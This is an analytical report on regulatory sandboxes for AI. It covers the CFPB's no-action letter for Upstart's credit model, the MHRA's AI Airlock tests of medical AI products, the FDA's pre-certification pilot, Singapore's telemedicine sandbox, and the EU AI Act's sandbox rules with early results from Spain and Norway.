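These replies do not refute Allen's best point. The FCA did not need to waive a rule to learn about the banks, and regulators can learn about a new technology by talking to start-ups informally. The funding research lends this some support, because if chief executives who already know financial law benefit less from the British sandbox, then much of its value lies in the advice. The FCA's AI Live Testing, which relaxes no rules, fits that conclusion better than a programme of waivers would.

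Access to funding is another reason to doubt that results from fintech carry over to AI. Cristie Ford and Quinn Ashkenazy, whose work on sandboxes for legal services Allen cites, argue that loosening rules suits closed industries with little innovation. AI already has plenty of innovation and investors. The best-supported benefit of a financial sandbox is that small, unknown firms find funding more easily. That may matter to a start-up building a product on someone else's model, but it does very little for a company that can already raise billions.

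Allen also doubts that generative AI is useful enough to justify loosening any rules, citing a model that miscounted the letters in "strawberry" and Google and Microsoft's struggle to find customers for their stand-alone AI tools. These examples date from 2024 and early 2025, and this part of the argument is less convincing now. Allen's points about skewed samples and capture do not depend on it, and if anything, officials will find more capable models harder to question.

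### A letter for a credit model

The American company Upstart provides banks with an AI model that predicts whether loan applicants will repay. It is a narrow tool, unlike a frontier model, but few AI products have such a full public record of what happened under a regulator's promise not to take enforcement action.

Lenders usually rely on credit history. Upstart's model also used applicants' education and employment, which could help people who had never borrowed before but could also disadvantage graduates of historically Black colleges. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and certain other traits. At the time, regulators also applied it to unintended discrimination, under a doctrine called disparate impact. A lender could break the law by using a model that disadvantaged one group more than others if a less discriminatory model would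 have met its business needs.

In September 2017 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces the Act, gave Upstart its first no-action letter. In it, CFPB staff stated that they had no present intention of recommending action against the model Upstart had described in its application. In return, Upstart would tell the CFPB who applied, how it used the model to choose among them and whether the model widened access to credit.

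The CFPB published the results in 2019 in *An update on credit access and the Bureau's first No-Action Letter*. Upstart's model approved 27 per cent more applicants than a traditional model would have, at interest rates 16 per cent lower on average. Approvals rose by 23 to 29 per cent in every racial, ethnic and sex group tested. Applicants with middling credit scores, between 620 and 660, were about twice as likely to get a loan. Upstart found no gaps between groups that would require further investigation under its compliance plan.

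Upstart produced these numbers, and the CFPB did not repeat the analysis. The traditional model used for comparison was hypothetical, and Upstart had validated it too. The comparison also combined two changes, the new data and the machine learning, so it could not show whether asking about someone's university helped.

A model can approve more people in every group and still leave a large gap between groups. In an invented example, a traditional model approves 40 per cent of white applicants and 30 per cent of Black applicants, while a new model approves 50 and 38 per cent. Approval rates rise for both groups, but the rate for Black applicants only goes from 75 to 76 per cent of the white rate, so the relative gap hardly changes.

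Two advocacy groups, the Student Borrower Protection Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, raised concerns about the education data in 2020. Upstart agreed with them to let the law firm Relman Colfax examine its model as an independent monitor. The firm's last report on its three years of work, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), found that no single variable seemed to be acting as a proxy for race, but that Black applicants had significantly lower approval rates. The monitor considered a gap practically significant when one group's approval rate was below 90 per cent of another's and chance was an unlikely explanation.

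Such a gap is common in credit models and does not in itself break the law, but it means the lender should look for a fairer model that works about as well. The monitor, Relman Colfax, found one that probably qualified but could not recommend it because Upstart had updated its own model before the analysis was finished.

### Why the letter ended

The CFPB had meanwhile renewed Upstart's no-action letter for three years in November 2020. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB issues order terminating Upstart no-action letter* (2022), the new letter also ruled out action over unfair, deceptive or abusive practices, and Upstart had to tell the CFPB before making any significant change to the model. Upstart's shares began trading in December 2020, and in 2021 its partner banks made 1.3 million loans worth $11.8 billion. The letter now protected a mass-market product, whereas the FCA would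 have capped the number of customers in a test.

In April 2022 Upstart told the CFPB that it wanted to add a large number of new variables to its model. The CFPB asked for more time to study them. Upstart said it needed to respond quickly to the market and asked to end its no-action letter early. The CFPB ended the letter that June.

The CFPB said in the termination order that it had never done the analysis needed to decide whether the model broke the anti-discrimination law, which was the main legal question about the product. Almost five years had passed since the first letter, and the CFPB had received the company's figures throughout.

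Investors and customers may well have taken the CFPB's letter to Upstart as an endorsement. The CFPB had said from the start that it was not one, but later noted in a policy statement that outsiders seemed to have read it that way (CFPB 2025). Other companies had similar models, and Upstart became a leader in the market after getting the letter. The CFPB also found evidence that Payactiv, which gives workers advances on their wages, was using a sandbox approval in its marketing to suggest official backing. British investors seem to have treated admission to the FCA's sandbox in much the same way, so a disclaimer is probably not enough to stop people from reading approval as endorsement.

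The product kept changing, which was the harder problem. The CFPB wrote its letter for the model in Upstart's application, but the company advertised a model that "improves constantly" as it learned from daily repayment data. If a review takes longer than the time between updates, the reviewers are always studying a version that customers no longer use. Even the monitor had this problem, despite its expert statisticians and unusually good access to Upstart's data.

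A regulator could deal with changes to a product by tying its permission to one version. In January 2025 the CFPB issued a sandbox policy under which an approval would lapse as soon as the product no longer matched its description, unless the firm obtained an amended approval. The CFPB would also invite competitors to apply for the same relief and forbid firms to advertise it. Such a policy would suit a product that changes once a year, but a firm that changes its model every month would have to keep reapplying or go without protection.

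The monitor recommended that Upstart apply the same test to every update of its model, checking for gaps between groups with agreed methods and thresholds, and search for a fairer model whenever it found a gap. Upstart accepted nearly all of this and now tests before each update. For a model that changes often, a standing test is more useful than a verdict on a single version, provided someone outside the company can check the results.

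One disagreement remained, over how much accuracy a lender must give up for a fairer model. The monitor would have accepted an alternative whose performance fell within the existing model's margin of uncertainty. Upstart objected that this would sacrifice too much accuracy, which its business with lenders and investors depended on. Relman Colfax warned that lenders will rarely adopt a fairer model if it must match the old one's accuracy exactly, because they have already tuned the old one to be as accurate as possible. The dispute was about what the law requires, so more data would not have settled it. The monitor and the parties jointly asked regulators for guidance.

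The monitorship had found a gap in the rules that affected every lender using such models, the kind of discovery sandbox supporters hope for, but no regulator filled the gap. The CFPB withdrew its new sandbox policy in May 2025, four months after issuing it, according to Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025). In April 2026 it stopped using disparate impact under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026). *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a briefing by the law firm Cooley, places the change among the Trump administration's wider moves to curb fair-lending enforcement. Since 21 July 2026, every American lender has had part of the protection that Upstart once needed a letter to get.

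## What have health regulators learned from sandboxes for medical AI?

The CFPB never settled whether Upstart's model was lawful. Medical regulators start with more ways to judge an AI tool, because doctors can check its answers against clinical guidelines and hospitals can already report harm through national systems. In 2024 Britain's regulator of medicines and medical devices, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), opened a sandbox called the AI Airlock. It accepts AI products with a medical purpose, which British law counts as medical devices.

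### A sandbox that relaxes no rules

The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) describes three kinds of test. In a simulation, regulators, clinicians and engineers work through scenarios at a workshop. In a virtual test, the company runs its product on real or synthetic data. In a real-world test, the product runs in a hospital beside the clinicians, but nobody uses its output to decide a patient's care. In the second phase, however, the tests called "real-world" used past or synthetic records.

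The MHRA reports no waivers, and it told applicants that selection "does not constitute a regulatory approval". A company that completes the Airlock must still meet every ordinary requirement before selling its product. The Airlock provides advice and supervised technical testing. Bud's customers used its app during the FCA's test, whereas no patient depends on a product in the Airlock. This makes the tests very safe, but they cannot show whether a product harms or helps patients.

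### Four products in the pilot

About 40 developers applied for the pilot and the MHRA chose five. One went into administration, and the other four finished in March 2025.

AutoMedica tested SmartGuideline, which uses a large language model to answer clinicians' questions. These models sometimes produce fluent but false statements, known as hallucinations. SmartGuideline is designed to prevent them by retrieving passages from official guidelines, from which the model then writes its answer. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation. Doctors put questions to SmartGuideline or ChatGPT-4o without knowing which they were using. Evaluators found no hallucinations in SmartGuideline's 436 answers and 23 in ChatGPT-4o's 436.

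The difference is too large to be chance. But by the rule of three, 436 answers without a hallucination only rule out a hallucination rate above about 1 in 145. At that rate, a service answering 100,000 questions would give nearly 700 false answers. AutoMedica did not have time to compare the tool with clinicians looking up guidelines themselves, so the test cannot show whether the tool would make care safer.

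Preventing hallucinations also left some questions unanswered. An early version of SmartGuideline failed to answer 35 of 413 questions. The later version failed on only five of 436, but it could still give no answer when asked for the "referral criteria" for leg ulcers, even though it answered when asked for the "signs that indicate need for referral". The pilot team rated these omissions as carrying no clinical risk, because a doctor who gets no answer has nothing to act on. That seems too generous, since a busy doctor may then not refer the patient. The MHRA did recommend that guidance encourage retrieval and that developers retest the whole product after any such change, in case omissions rise.

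OncoFlow's product prepares cancer cases for the meetings where specialists agree on treatment. The company expected a trade-off between simple rule-based software, which would be easier to explain, and language models, which would perform better. But the rule-based software performed so badly that the company concentrated on explaining the language models. In a survey of 16 clinicians, three-quarters said understanding the AI's reasoning was extremely important, and only one clinician would accept a recommendation without any reasoning. The survey did not show whether explanations help clinicians catch mistakes. OncoFlow also used retrieval and still had a hallucination rate of 3.4 per cent.

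Philips was developing a tool that writes the summary at the end of a radiology report. The company used a language model to produce 4,000 synthetic reports for testing, and another model to mark the summaries. Two radiologists disagreed with the automated marks 25 per cent of the time on accuracy and 35 per cent on completeness. The marking model gave higher marks to summaries that recommended a next step, even an inappropriate one. Human marking wasn't fully reliable either. When two radiologists from Philips compared 20 synthetic reports with the originals, their scores showed no significant agreement.

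The fourth company, Newton's Tree, makes a dashboard that monitors AI tools after hospitals start using them. It tested the dashboard with chest X-ray software in Leeds and Glasgow. The people reading X-rays in Glasgow agreed with the software more often as the study went on, while agreement in Leeds stayed fairly steady. The Glasgow readers were four trainees, some working at night. The Leeds readers were three radiographers with over ten years' experience and one trainee, all working office hours.

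The MHRA called the Glasgow result "a pattern of over-reliance", but the evidence does not support so firm a conclusion. The analysis was unfinished, one of the four readers could account for the trend, and people may agree with software more often because they have learned from it. The test shows that a dashboard can reveal a rise in agreement almost as it happens, early enough for a hospital to investigate.

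The MHRA saw neither the companies' technical files nor the datasets they tested on. It considered this acceptable because the aim was to find gaps in the rules, not to judge whether a product complied. In the second phase, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report*, the companies carried out all the virtual and real-world testing and the analysis. The MHRA helped shape the questions and methods, so the results are more credible than marketing claims but carry less weight than a regulator's inspection.

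### Seven products in the second phase

The second phase ran from April 2025 to May 2026. The MHRA chose seven products from 51 applications. Three went through virtual and real-world tests, and the other four took part only in workshops:

| Product | Use | Main question | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORTUS | Writes notes of consultations | When does note-taking become clinical advice? | All three |
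| Safe Summarisation | Summarises records when patients leave hospital | How can the NHS monitor and update it? | All three |
| PANProfiler | Reads bowel-cancer slides | Which measures of accuracy suit it? | All three |
| Nu and Aegis | Support weight loss | When does wellness support become medical? | Workshop |
| Eye2Gene | Detects genetic eye disease | How can one monitor it with so few patients? | Workshop |
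| DeepX AI | Sorts skin lesions | Does it work on every skin tone? | Workshop |
| Octopath | Reads cancer slides | How should one judge software that sees more than people? | Workshop |

The most useful result in the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) came from TORTUS, whose product has one safeguard that removes hallucinated content and another that blocks attempts to manipulate the model. The first worked in both the laboratory and real use. The second worked well in the laboratory but made no significant difference in real use, because doctors rarely tried to trick the product.

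Without active safeguards, about 39 per cent of TORTUS's real-world notes showed signs of going beyond the product's stated purpose, for example by moving from recording a consultation towards making a diagnosis. Safeguards cut this to 20 per cent. British law classifies a medical device largely by the purpose its maker states, and officials do not check that stated purpose when a maker registers a device in the lowest-risk class. A note-taking tool can therefore start doing the work of a more strictly regulated product without its maker changing anything.

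The weight-loss company Numan raised the same problem at a workshop. General diet advice seemed harmless to the participants, but they began to see the product as a medical device once it also remembered a customer's history and explained their blood results. Each addition had looked minor, so the MHRA advises companies to review features together as well as one at a time.

Many developers rely on a clinician to check the AI's work, but the second phase gave reasons to doubt that this protection lasts. TORTUS had a precision of 0.989, so roughly 1 item in 90 was wrong. Workshop participants warned that people who see so few errors stop looking for them. The clinicians admitted that they could not guarantee more than 99 per cent accuracy in their own transcription, so the AI should not be judged against perfection. Hospitals could check whether staff are becoming less attentive by recording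 how long they spend on each review and how much they edit.

### Permission for a product that changes

A "predetermined change control plan" may solve medical regulators' problem with products that, like Upstart's model, change faster than officials can review them. The developer and its assessor agree in advance which changes the developer may make, what evidence each needs, and when to reverse one. NHS England drafted such a plan for Safe Summarisation. It covers changing the prompts and even replacing the underlying language model, and it blocks a change if the new version fails set checks on measures such as hallucination and completeness. The NHS would monitor the same measures in daily use.

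This suits products built on another company's general-purpose model, because the supplier may update that model and change how the product behaves. The size of a technical change doesn't reliably indicate its importance. For example, DeepX suggested removing, in stages, the requirement for a clinician to confirm each result, which could change the risk a great deal even if the model stayed the same.

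British law had no formal provision for these plans during the tests. While the MHRA was preparing its report, the government published draft regulations that would provide for them, but only for devices that an outside certifier assesses, which would exclude PANProfiler. The MHRA does not credit the Airlock with this change, and such plans were already being discussed internationally.

The evidence that the Airlock helped its participants is stronger than the evidence that it has changed regulation. The pilot produced 40 recommendations and the second phase produced 31, which feed into a national commission on regulating AI in healthcare that advises the MHRA. As of July 2026, the MHRA had not named a rule it had changed because of these recommendations. Companies in the pilot gained knowledge of the rules, publicity and legitimacy. Woodnewton, the agency that evaluated the second phase,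 found participants very satisfied with the programme, but their most consistent request was for clearer guidance that would apply to everyone.

The government has funded a third phase for three years from April 2026. On 23 November the MHRA and NICE, which writes guidelines for the health service, opened a separate Airlock for mental health, partly funded by the charity Wellcome. The MHRA's announcement, *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (2026), cites research suggesting that 37 per cent of adults have used an AI chatbot for their mental health or wellbeing. Only some of these chatbots have a medical purpose and count as medical devices. The two bodies will probably learn most about products whose makers accept that their product is medical, since those companies have the clearest reason to apply.

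### An American pilot that the law did not allow

In 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began a "pre-certification" pilot to try assessing the company instead of the product. The theory was that a firm with good engineering and safety practices should need less review of each new piece of medical software. FDA staff visited firms, interviewed engineers and clinicians, and collected data such as complaints, defects and how often a firm had to withdraw an update.

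Nine companies took part in the FDA's pilot. The FDA explains in *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022) that American law requires an agency to get White House approval before it demands the same information from ten or more people or firms. The FDA also confined formal trials to one approval route for new types of device, which left it with too few products to learn much. It could not limit the experiment to participants either, because any special conditions it set for a participant's device would also have applied to equivalent devices from other companies.

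The FDA ran the two systems side by side. Every product went through normal review, while officials tested whether a mock application, based on an appraisal of the company and a shorter product review, would have given them enough information. This method can safely test whether officials would reach the same decision under a system the law does not allow. It can't show how companies would behave if the appraisal replaced part of the review, because everyone knows the normal review is still there to catch mistakes. To learn that, a legislature would first have to let the regulator make the replacement, at least temporarily.

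The FDA ended the pilot in September 2022, concluding that its approach was "not practical to implement" under existing law. More legal power would not have solved every problem, because the FDA also found that appraising a company could not replace checks of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. A good company can still make a bad product, so this finding is also relevant when an AI developer asks regulators to rely on its internal safety practices. The FDA published its negative result and named the change in law it would need, which is more than many sandbox operators have done.

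### From a sandbox to a licence in Singapore

Singapore's Ministry of Health opened a sandbox for telemedicine, mostly video consultations with doctors, in April 2018. The sandbox was not specifically for AI, but it led to a general rule. Telemedicine fell outside the licensing law at the time (Conventus Law, 2018), so instead of getting relief from rules, participants accepted safety conditions that competitors outside the sandbox did not face.

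The ministry worked with 11 providers and closed the sandbox in February 2021. According to Sidley's *Singapore to License Telemedicine Service Providers From 2022* (2021), officials believed the sandbox had served its purpose of identifying the risks and devising ways to reduce them. They then opened a voluntary public list of providers as a step towards compulsory licensing.

The ministry planned to license telemedicine from the start, as officials stated in *MOH Launches First Regulatory Sandbox to Support Development of Telemedicine*. The sandbox therefore did not prompt that decision, but it could influence the content of the licence. Having this plan probably helped, because officials knew what decision the results were for, and the providers knew that their special status would end, unlike that of the Canadian crypto platforms.

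Licensing did not end the problems. Baker McKenzie's legal briefing *Singapore* reports that in April 2025 one provider promised its consultations would last at least a minute before a doctor issued a sick note. In response, the ministry reminded licence holders that they are responsible for the care they provide. A sandbox with eleven volunteers working closely with officials is unlikely to show what a provider will do later, when it has many more patients and less supervision.

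### Medicine without a doctor's check

Sandle (2026), in *Healthcare AI sandbox points to the next regulatory test*, calls Israel's healthcare AI sandbox an important test case for "autonomous medicine" and argues that the public will trust such systems only with transparent evidence, strong oversight and clear accountability.

The Airlock's method would not be enough for AI that acts without a doctor. Running a product silently beside a doctor shows how often the two disagree, but not what happens to patients when no doctor is there to correct it. At some point officials have to let the AI act on a small scale, as Utah is doing with prescription renewals, and track what happens to the patients.

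### Does medicine give regulators better evidence than finance?

Health sandboxes have produced better evidence than financial ones about product errors, but almost none about whether patients are harmed. The MHRA published exact numbers of errors and tests and, for AutoMedica, a comparison with another product, whereas tests in the FCA's sandbox mostly tracked business aims. AutoMedica could also grade each error by likelihood and severity, using an established standard for medical devices. Few financial firms have an equivalent standard for grading bad advice.

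But these advantages come from medicine rather than from the sandbox, and they are incomplete. Octopath's software found 32 per cent more dividing cells than pathologists did, and laboratory staining suggested that many of the extra ones were real. If so, scoring the software by its agreement with pathologists would count correct detections as errors. For Eye2Gene, genetic tests often fail to settle whether a diagnosis was correct. Testing was also brief. The MHRA's *How the AI Airlock is charting a path for regulating AI* (2025) calls the results "only a snapshot" of the companies' wider testing, and technical experts in the second phase wanted 6 to 12 months for tests that lasted about five months.

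Ethics review seems to have added little, because the hospital tests were not clinical investigations, the formal studies that try a device on patients. Incident reporting could not add much either while the products had no influence on care, and it may not work well for AI even once products do influence care. The MHRA found that clinicians and manufacturers underuse Britain's reporting systems, and that people often notice over-reliance on an AI or a decline in its performance only after someone has been harmed, if at all. Workshop participants also feared that if clinicians reported every disagreement with an AI, the serious cases would be hard to find.

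## How do the European Union's AI sandboxes work, and what have the early ones produced?

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, requires each member state to provide at least one AI sandbox, whereas the MHRA opened the AI Airlock by choice and could close it. The Act came into force in August 2024. Its heaviest duties fall on "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment showing that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. Legislators hoped that sandboxes would help firms prepare for this assessment.

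EU countries originally had until 2 August 2026 to open their sandboxes. Nine days before that deadline, the EU published the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which extended it to 2 August 2027. The legislators acknowledged that technical standards and national arrangements for enforcing the AI Act were both late. A country may run its own sandbox, share one with others, or join an existing one that gives its firms equivalent coverage.

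### From application to exit report

Any company that provides an AI system, or plans to, can apply, alone or with a customer that will use the system. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 58*, selection criteria must be transparent and fair, and the authority must decide within three months. Small firms take part for free unless a test involves exceptional costs. The European Commission's draft detailed rules would let authorities recover costs from larger companies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft Implementing Regulation*.

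The firm and the authority then agree a sandbox plan, which covers the test's objectives, conditions, timeframe and methods. The Act sets no maximum time in the sandbox. The time allowed should suit the project's complexity and scale, and the authority can extend it. This flexibility is useful, since the Airlock's technical experts wanted more time than they got.

If a test reveals a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the firm has to reduce it. If the risk can't be effectively reduced, the authority can suspend the test temporarily or permanently under *Article 57* of the AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu). It must then inform the AI Office, the part of the Commission that helps to enforce the Act.

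At the end, the authority writes an exit report on the activities, the results and what it learned. The firm can also ask for written proof of what it completed. Officials who police the market and the outside bodies that certify some products must take both documents "positively into account" and speed up their assessment to a reasonable extent.

An exit report still does not certify the product. *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) points out that completing a sandbox test does not give a firm the presumption of compliance it would get by following the EU's official technical standards, called harmonised standards. That presumption applies to the requirements those standards cover.

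The rules on who can read the exit report are a weakness. The Commission and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, on which every member state has a representative, can see it only if the firm agrees, and making it public also requires the authority's agreement. A company whose test went badly can therefore keep the details from the people best placed to change the law. National authorities must also send the AI Office and the Board annual reports covering incidents, lessons and any changes they recommend to the Act. They must publish these reports or abstracts of them, so what other countries learn will depend heavily on how much detail the authorities include.

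### Exactly what the Act relaxes

A participant that keeps to its plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith will not face administrative fines for breaching the AI Act. This is the main relief participants get. They must still meet the Act's requirements, and the authority can still order them to correct a fault.

For most breaches, the Act's maximum fine is the higher of €15 million and 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, or the lower of the two for small firms. A start-up with a turnover of €2 million therefore risks at most €60,000, while a company with a turnover of €10 billion risks up to €300 million. Small firms can enter the sandboxes for free, but the protection from fines that the sandboxes offer is worth much more to large firms.

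Protection from fines under other laws is narrower. A recruitment company that tests software on real CVs could break data protection law as well as the AI Act. It avoids a data protection fine only if the data protection authority actively helped supervise the test and gave guidance on compliance.

Anyone harmed by the test can still seek compensation from the firm under existing EU and national liability law. In the comparison of the mortgage adviser and the voice-cloning firm, neither firm would avoid any liability, which removes the largest part of the voice-cloning firm's gain. This safeguard against arbitrage is incomplete, because a job applicant whom an AI system wrongly rejects may never find out that a system was involved. In such cases, a fine may be the only penalty that deters the firm.

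### Tests on real people and their data

When a sandbox test involves the public, the authority and the firm must agree on specific safeguards. Article 60 of the Act also allows firms to test high-risk systems on people without joining a sandbox. They submit a plan to the national authority and can normally proceed if the authority does not answer within 30 days. A test may last up to six months and can be extended once by up to six more. People must normally give informed consent and can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. Someone must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

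Article 76 of the Act lets authorities drop two of Article 60's conditions for tests inside a sandbox: the time limit and the requirement to protect people who are vulnerable because of their age or a disability. An authority might have a good reason to extend a test, but it is hard to see why children should need less protection in a supervised one. The Act does not require authorities to explain either decision publicly.

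The Omnibus expanded the range of AI systems that can be tested outside sandboxes. Article 60 used to cover systems for uses such as hiring, education and credit, and now also covers products such as medical devices and toys. A new Article 60a lets countries permit similar tests for vehicles, trains and aircraft if they first notify the Commission of the frameworks for those tests. Article 60a carries over conditions from Article 60, but not the one about reversing decisions, presumably because physical harm from a collision can't be reversed.

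Article 59 relaxes the rule that an organisation that collected personal data for one purpose needs a legal ground to use it for another. Inside a sandbox, a developer may reuse lawfully collected data to build certain systems that serve a substantial public interest, in fields such as health, the environment, transport safety and public services. A team building a tool to detect cancer could use old hospital scans, for example, but a retailer could not use its customers' purchase records to build an advertising tool. The developer must show that anonymous or synthetic data would not be good enough, keep the data in an isolated environment and delete it afterwards. The processing must not lead to any decision that affects the people concerned.

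### The missing common rules

The Act requires the Commission to write common rules for all the sandboxes, covering selection, plans, exit reports and the terms for participants. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025) is a draft of these rules. A committee must consider the rules before they are adopted, according to *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a page by Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. The Commission had not adopted any by April 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026). In July the Omnibus added to what the rules must cover, so the Commission could not adopt its old draft unchanged. National authorities have been preparing sandboxes without knowing the final rules.

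The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU institutions' use of personal data, commented on the draft in March. EDPS (2026) asked the Commission to state explicitly that joining a sandbox does not by itself make it lawful to process personal data. Outside the public-interest projects that Article 59 covers, a developer still needs a legal basis under data protection law. The EDPS also asked that the sandbox plan list the categories of data involved and the safeguards for them.

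The draft's selection criteria would have required officials to judge the "economic viability" of each proposal. The EDPS replied that officials might find this impossible and that the Act contains no such criterion. The objection seems right, because an AI regulator has no special ability to predict which companies will succeed, and selecting them on that basis invites the capture that Allen warns of.

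The EDPS also suggested organising some sandboxes by technology instead of by industry. Staff running a hospital sandbox and a banking sandbox might each see a chatbot invent facts without discovering why, while staff running a sandbox for language models could study the cause and share the answer with both. The EDPS also asked for clarification of when authorities may publish an exit report, or its main findings, without the firm's agreement.

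The Omnibus now requires the common rules to specify how data protection authorities will take part in sandboxes and supervise them, one of the subjects the EDPS had raised.

### A European sandbox for developers with their own models

The Omnibus also added Article 57(3a), which allows the AI Office to open a sandbox at EU level. It would admit the AI systems that the AI Office supervises directly under Article 75(1). These are mainly systems built on a general-purpose model by the model's developer or another company in its corporate group. They also include systems that are part of the very large online platforms and search engines that the EU has designated for extra supervision.

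Suppose a frontier developer builds a recruitment assistant on its own model. The AI Office would supervise the assistant, and the developer could apply to the EU-level sandbox. A start-up that paid to use the same model and built a nearly identical assistant would fall under a national authority and apply to a national sandbox. The two companies could receive different advice about the same risk, so the AI Office has to work closely with national authorities.

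National authorities, however, remain responsible for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, in critical infrastructure and in the courts, and for some systems that police forces, border agencies and banks provide. A frontier developer that turned its model into a diagnostic device would therefore go to a national sandbox.

The AI Office's sandbox would give priority to small and medium-sized firms and somewhat larger ones. That will probably help few of them, because most small firms build on another company's model. The developers most likely to qualify are large ones, including foreign companies that come under the Act because they sell in the EU. Large developers would also gain the most from protection against fines, which the AI Office can impose in connection with the systems it supervises. If a company followed the office's bad advice in good faith, the office could not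 fine it for the result. The sandbox therefore gives the office a strong reason to hire people who understand the technology.

The EU-level sandbox would admit AI systems but not models. The AI Office could examine a chatbot, an automated office assistant or a search product, and limit how many people used it during the test. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties under the Act, and testing one product does not fulfil them.

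### Results from Spain and Norway

Spain set up a pilot sandbox by royal decree in November 2023, before the Act became law. In April 2025 the government chose 12 high-risk systems for it, from fields including employment, biometrics, essential services and critical infrastructure. The firms worked through the Act's requirements with official advisers before those requirements became binding, and officials used the experience to write guidance.

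In December 2025 the Spanish AI supervisory agency, AESIA, published 16 guides based on the pilot. Two are introductory, 13 cover specific duties such as risk management, human oversight and record-keeping, and the last explains a set of checklists. Any company can use them, even if it never applied to the sandbox. The guides benefit the public more than what most financial sandboxes have produced, particularly while the EU's technical standards are late.

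The guides are evidence of a limited kind of regulatory learning. They are manuals, so they explain how to measure a system's accuracy but do not report how accurate the 12 systems were or how many errors testing found. AESIA could probably have written parts of them without a pilot. Officials should have learned from working with real firms which instructions people misunderstood, but they could not learn from this whether following the guides reduces harm.

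Norway is outside the EU but applies the EU's data protection law. The Norwegian Data Protection Authority started an AI sandbox in 2020 and chose four projects from 25 applications in the first round. The authority cannot exempt anyone from the law. Its staff work through the legal problems with each participant, and the authority then publishes an exit report.

NAV, the Norwegian welfare agency, was one of the first participants. It wanted to predict how long people on sick leave would be away, so that its staff could decide whom to call to a meeting. The exit report concluded that the law allowed NAV to use such predictions to support its staff. It was less clear whether NAV could train the model on the records of past claimants, most of whom would not benefit from it. This uncertainty affects any public body that wants to train a model on its own records, and only legislators can resolve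 it.

A later project came closer to frontier AI. In 2024 the Norwegian University of Science and Technology used the sandbox to examine Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built on OpenAI's models. Copilot can search any email or document the employee has permission to open, including files that somebody forgot to restrict. An organisation therefore has to put its access permissions in order before switching the assistant on, and should start with a few staff and a few tasks. The project needed neither a large sample nor a waiver to reach this finding, which applied to every organisation considering the product.

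Norway's reports are mostly legal analysis. They explain what a developer may do with data but seldom measure how often a system makes errors, so they are weaker evidence on that point than the MHRA's reports. They do show more clearly than the MHRA's that an authority can publish what it learns and still attract applicants.

Other countries are starting with less experience. Some EU states, including France and Sweden, have run data protection sandboxes, while others have never designed or joined any sandbox, according to the Datasphere Initiative's *Sandboxes and AI innovation in Europe*. In 2024 Ahern identified fintech sandboxes in 19 of the 27 member states, though an official who has assessed payment apps may know little about testing a language model. The Commission is funding the EUSAIR project to support governments and start-ups.

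### Will firms shop around, or stay away?

Ahern, a legal scholar at Trinity College Dublin, studied how the 27 countries were preparing in June 2025. Ahern warned of "sandbox arbitrage", in which countries might run their sandboxes so differently that firms would choose the one that suited them best. Ahern also warned that firms might decide no sandbox was worth the trouble, since participation is voluntary.

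Countries have a motive to compete. Ahern notes that governments move early partly to make their countries attractive places to launch AI businesses. The European Parliamentary Research Service warns that some authorities will have more staff and money than others, and that providers may choose the less strict sandboxes.

The Act's main solution is mutual recognition, which requires that participation in one country's sandbox have the same legal effects throughout the EU. This spares firms the separate approvals that defeated most applicants for cross-border financial tests, but it also gives them more reason to shop around among authorities. One authority might spend five months testing a recruitment system on applicants of different ages, while another might spend six weeks reading the company's documents. If both exit reports carry the same legal weight everywhere, a firm in a hurry will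 choose the second authority.

Common rules should reduce the difference by standardising the application, the plan and the contents of the exit report, which would make a thin report easier to recognise. They cannot remove it, because the Act also requires the Commission to leave national authorities as much flexibility as possible, and a rule about what a report must contain does not ensure that officials test the system thoroughly. Publishing the exit reports would help more, since certifiers and rival authorities could then see how each sandbox reached its conclusions.

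A firm that finds a lenient sandbox still gains fairly little. It gets milder advice, protection from fines if it follows that advice, and perhaps a quicker assessment. But no sandbox can waive the Act's main requirements, liability remains, and an exit report creates no presumption that the product complies. These limits may make the sandboxes unattractive, but they also make it less dangerous for firms to shop among them, so addressing one of Ahern's two warnings could worsen the other problem. If legislators made the sandboxes more attractive by adding waivers or a presumption of compliance, they would need much stricter common rules first.

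The early programmes suggest that Ahern's second warning is too pessimistic about small firms. Norway had about six applicants for each place in its first round, and the Airlock also had far more applicants than places, though neither offered a waiver. Ahern also lists confidentiality among firms' concerns, but Norway found participants despite publishing its reports. Firms would usually follow harmonised standards instead, but these are late, so official advice should be more useful until they are ready. After that, a company with its own lawyers may prefer to follow the standards rather than show an unfinished product to the authority that could later investigate it.

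Differences in interpretation are probably a bigger risk to the public than firms deliberately shopping for a lenient authority. Two careful authorities can disagree about how much human oversight a recruitment tool needs, and firms will then build to different standards even if none of them sought out the weaker one. Ahern therefore wants the EU to take a firmer lead in coordinating national sandboxes, but does not propose replacing them with a central one.

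### A recommendation for everything else

Many AI products must also comply with laws unrelated to AI. A delivery robot, for example, needs permission to use the pavement, which an AI sandbox cannot give. On 9 September 2026 the Commission proposed a non-binding recommendation on sandboxes in general (Divissenko, *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, 2026). It would apply in areas that EU legislation does not yet cover (Europalov). According to a Dutch government note, the Commission had not prepared an impact assessment for it (1848.nl, *Fiche*, 2026).

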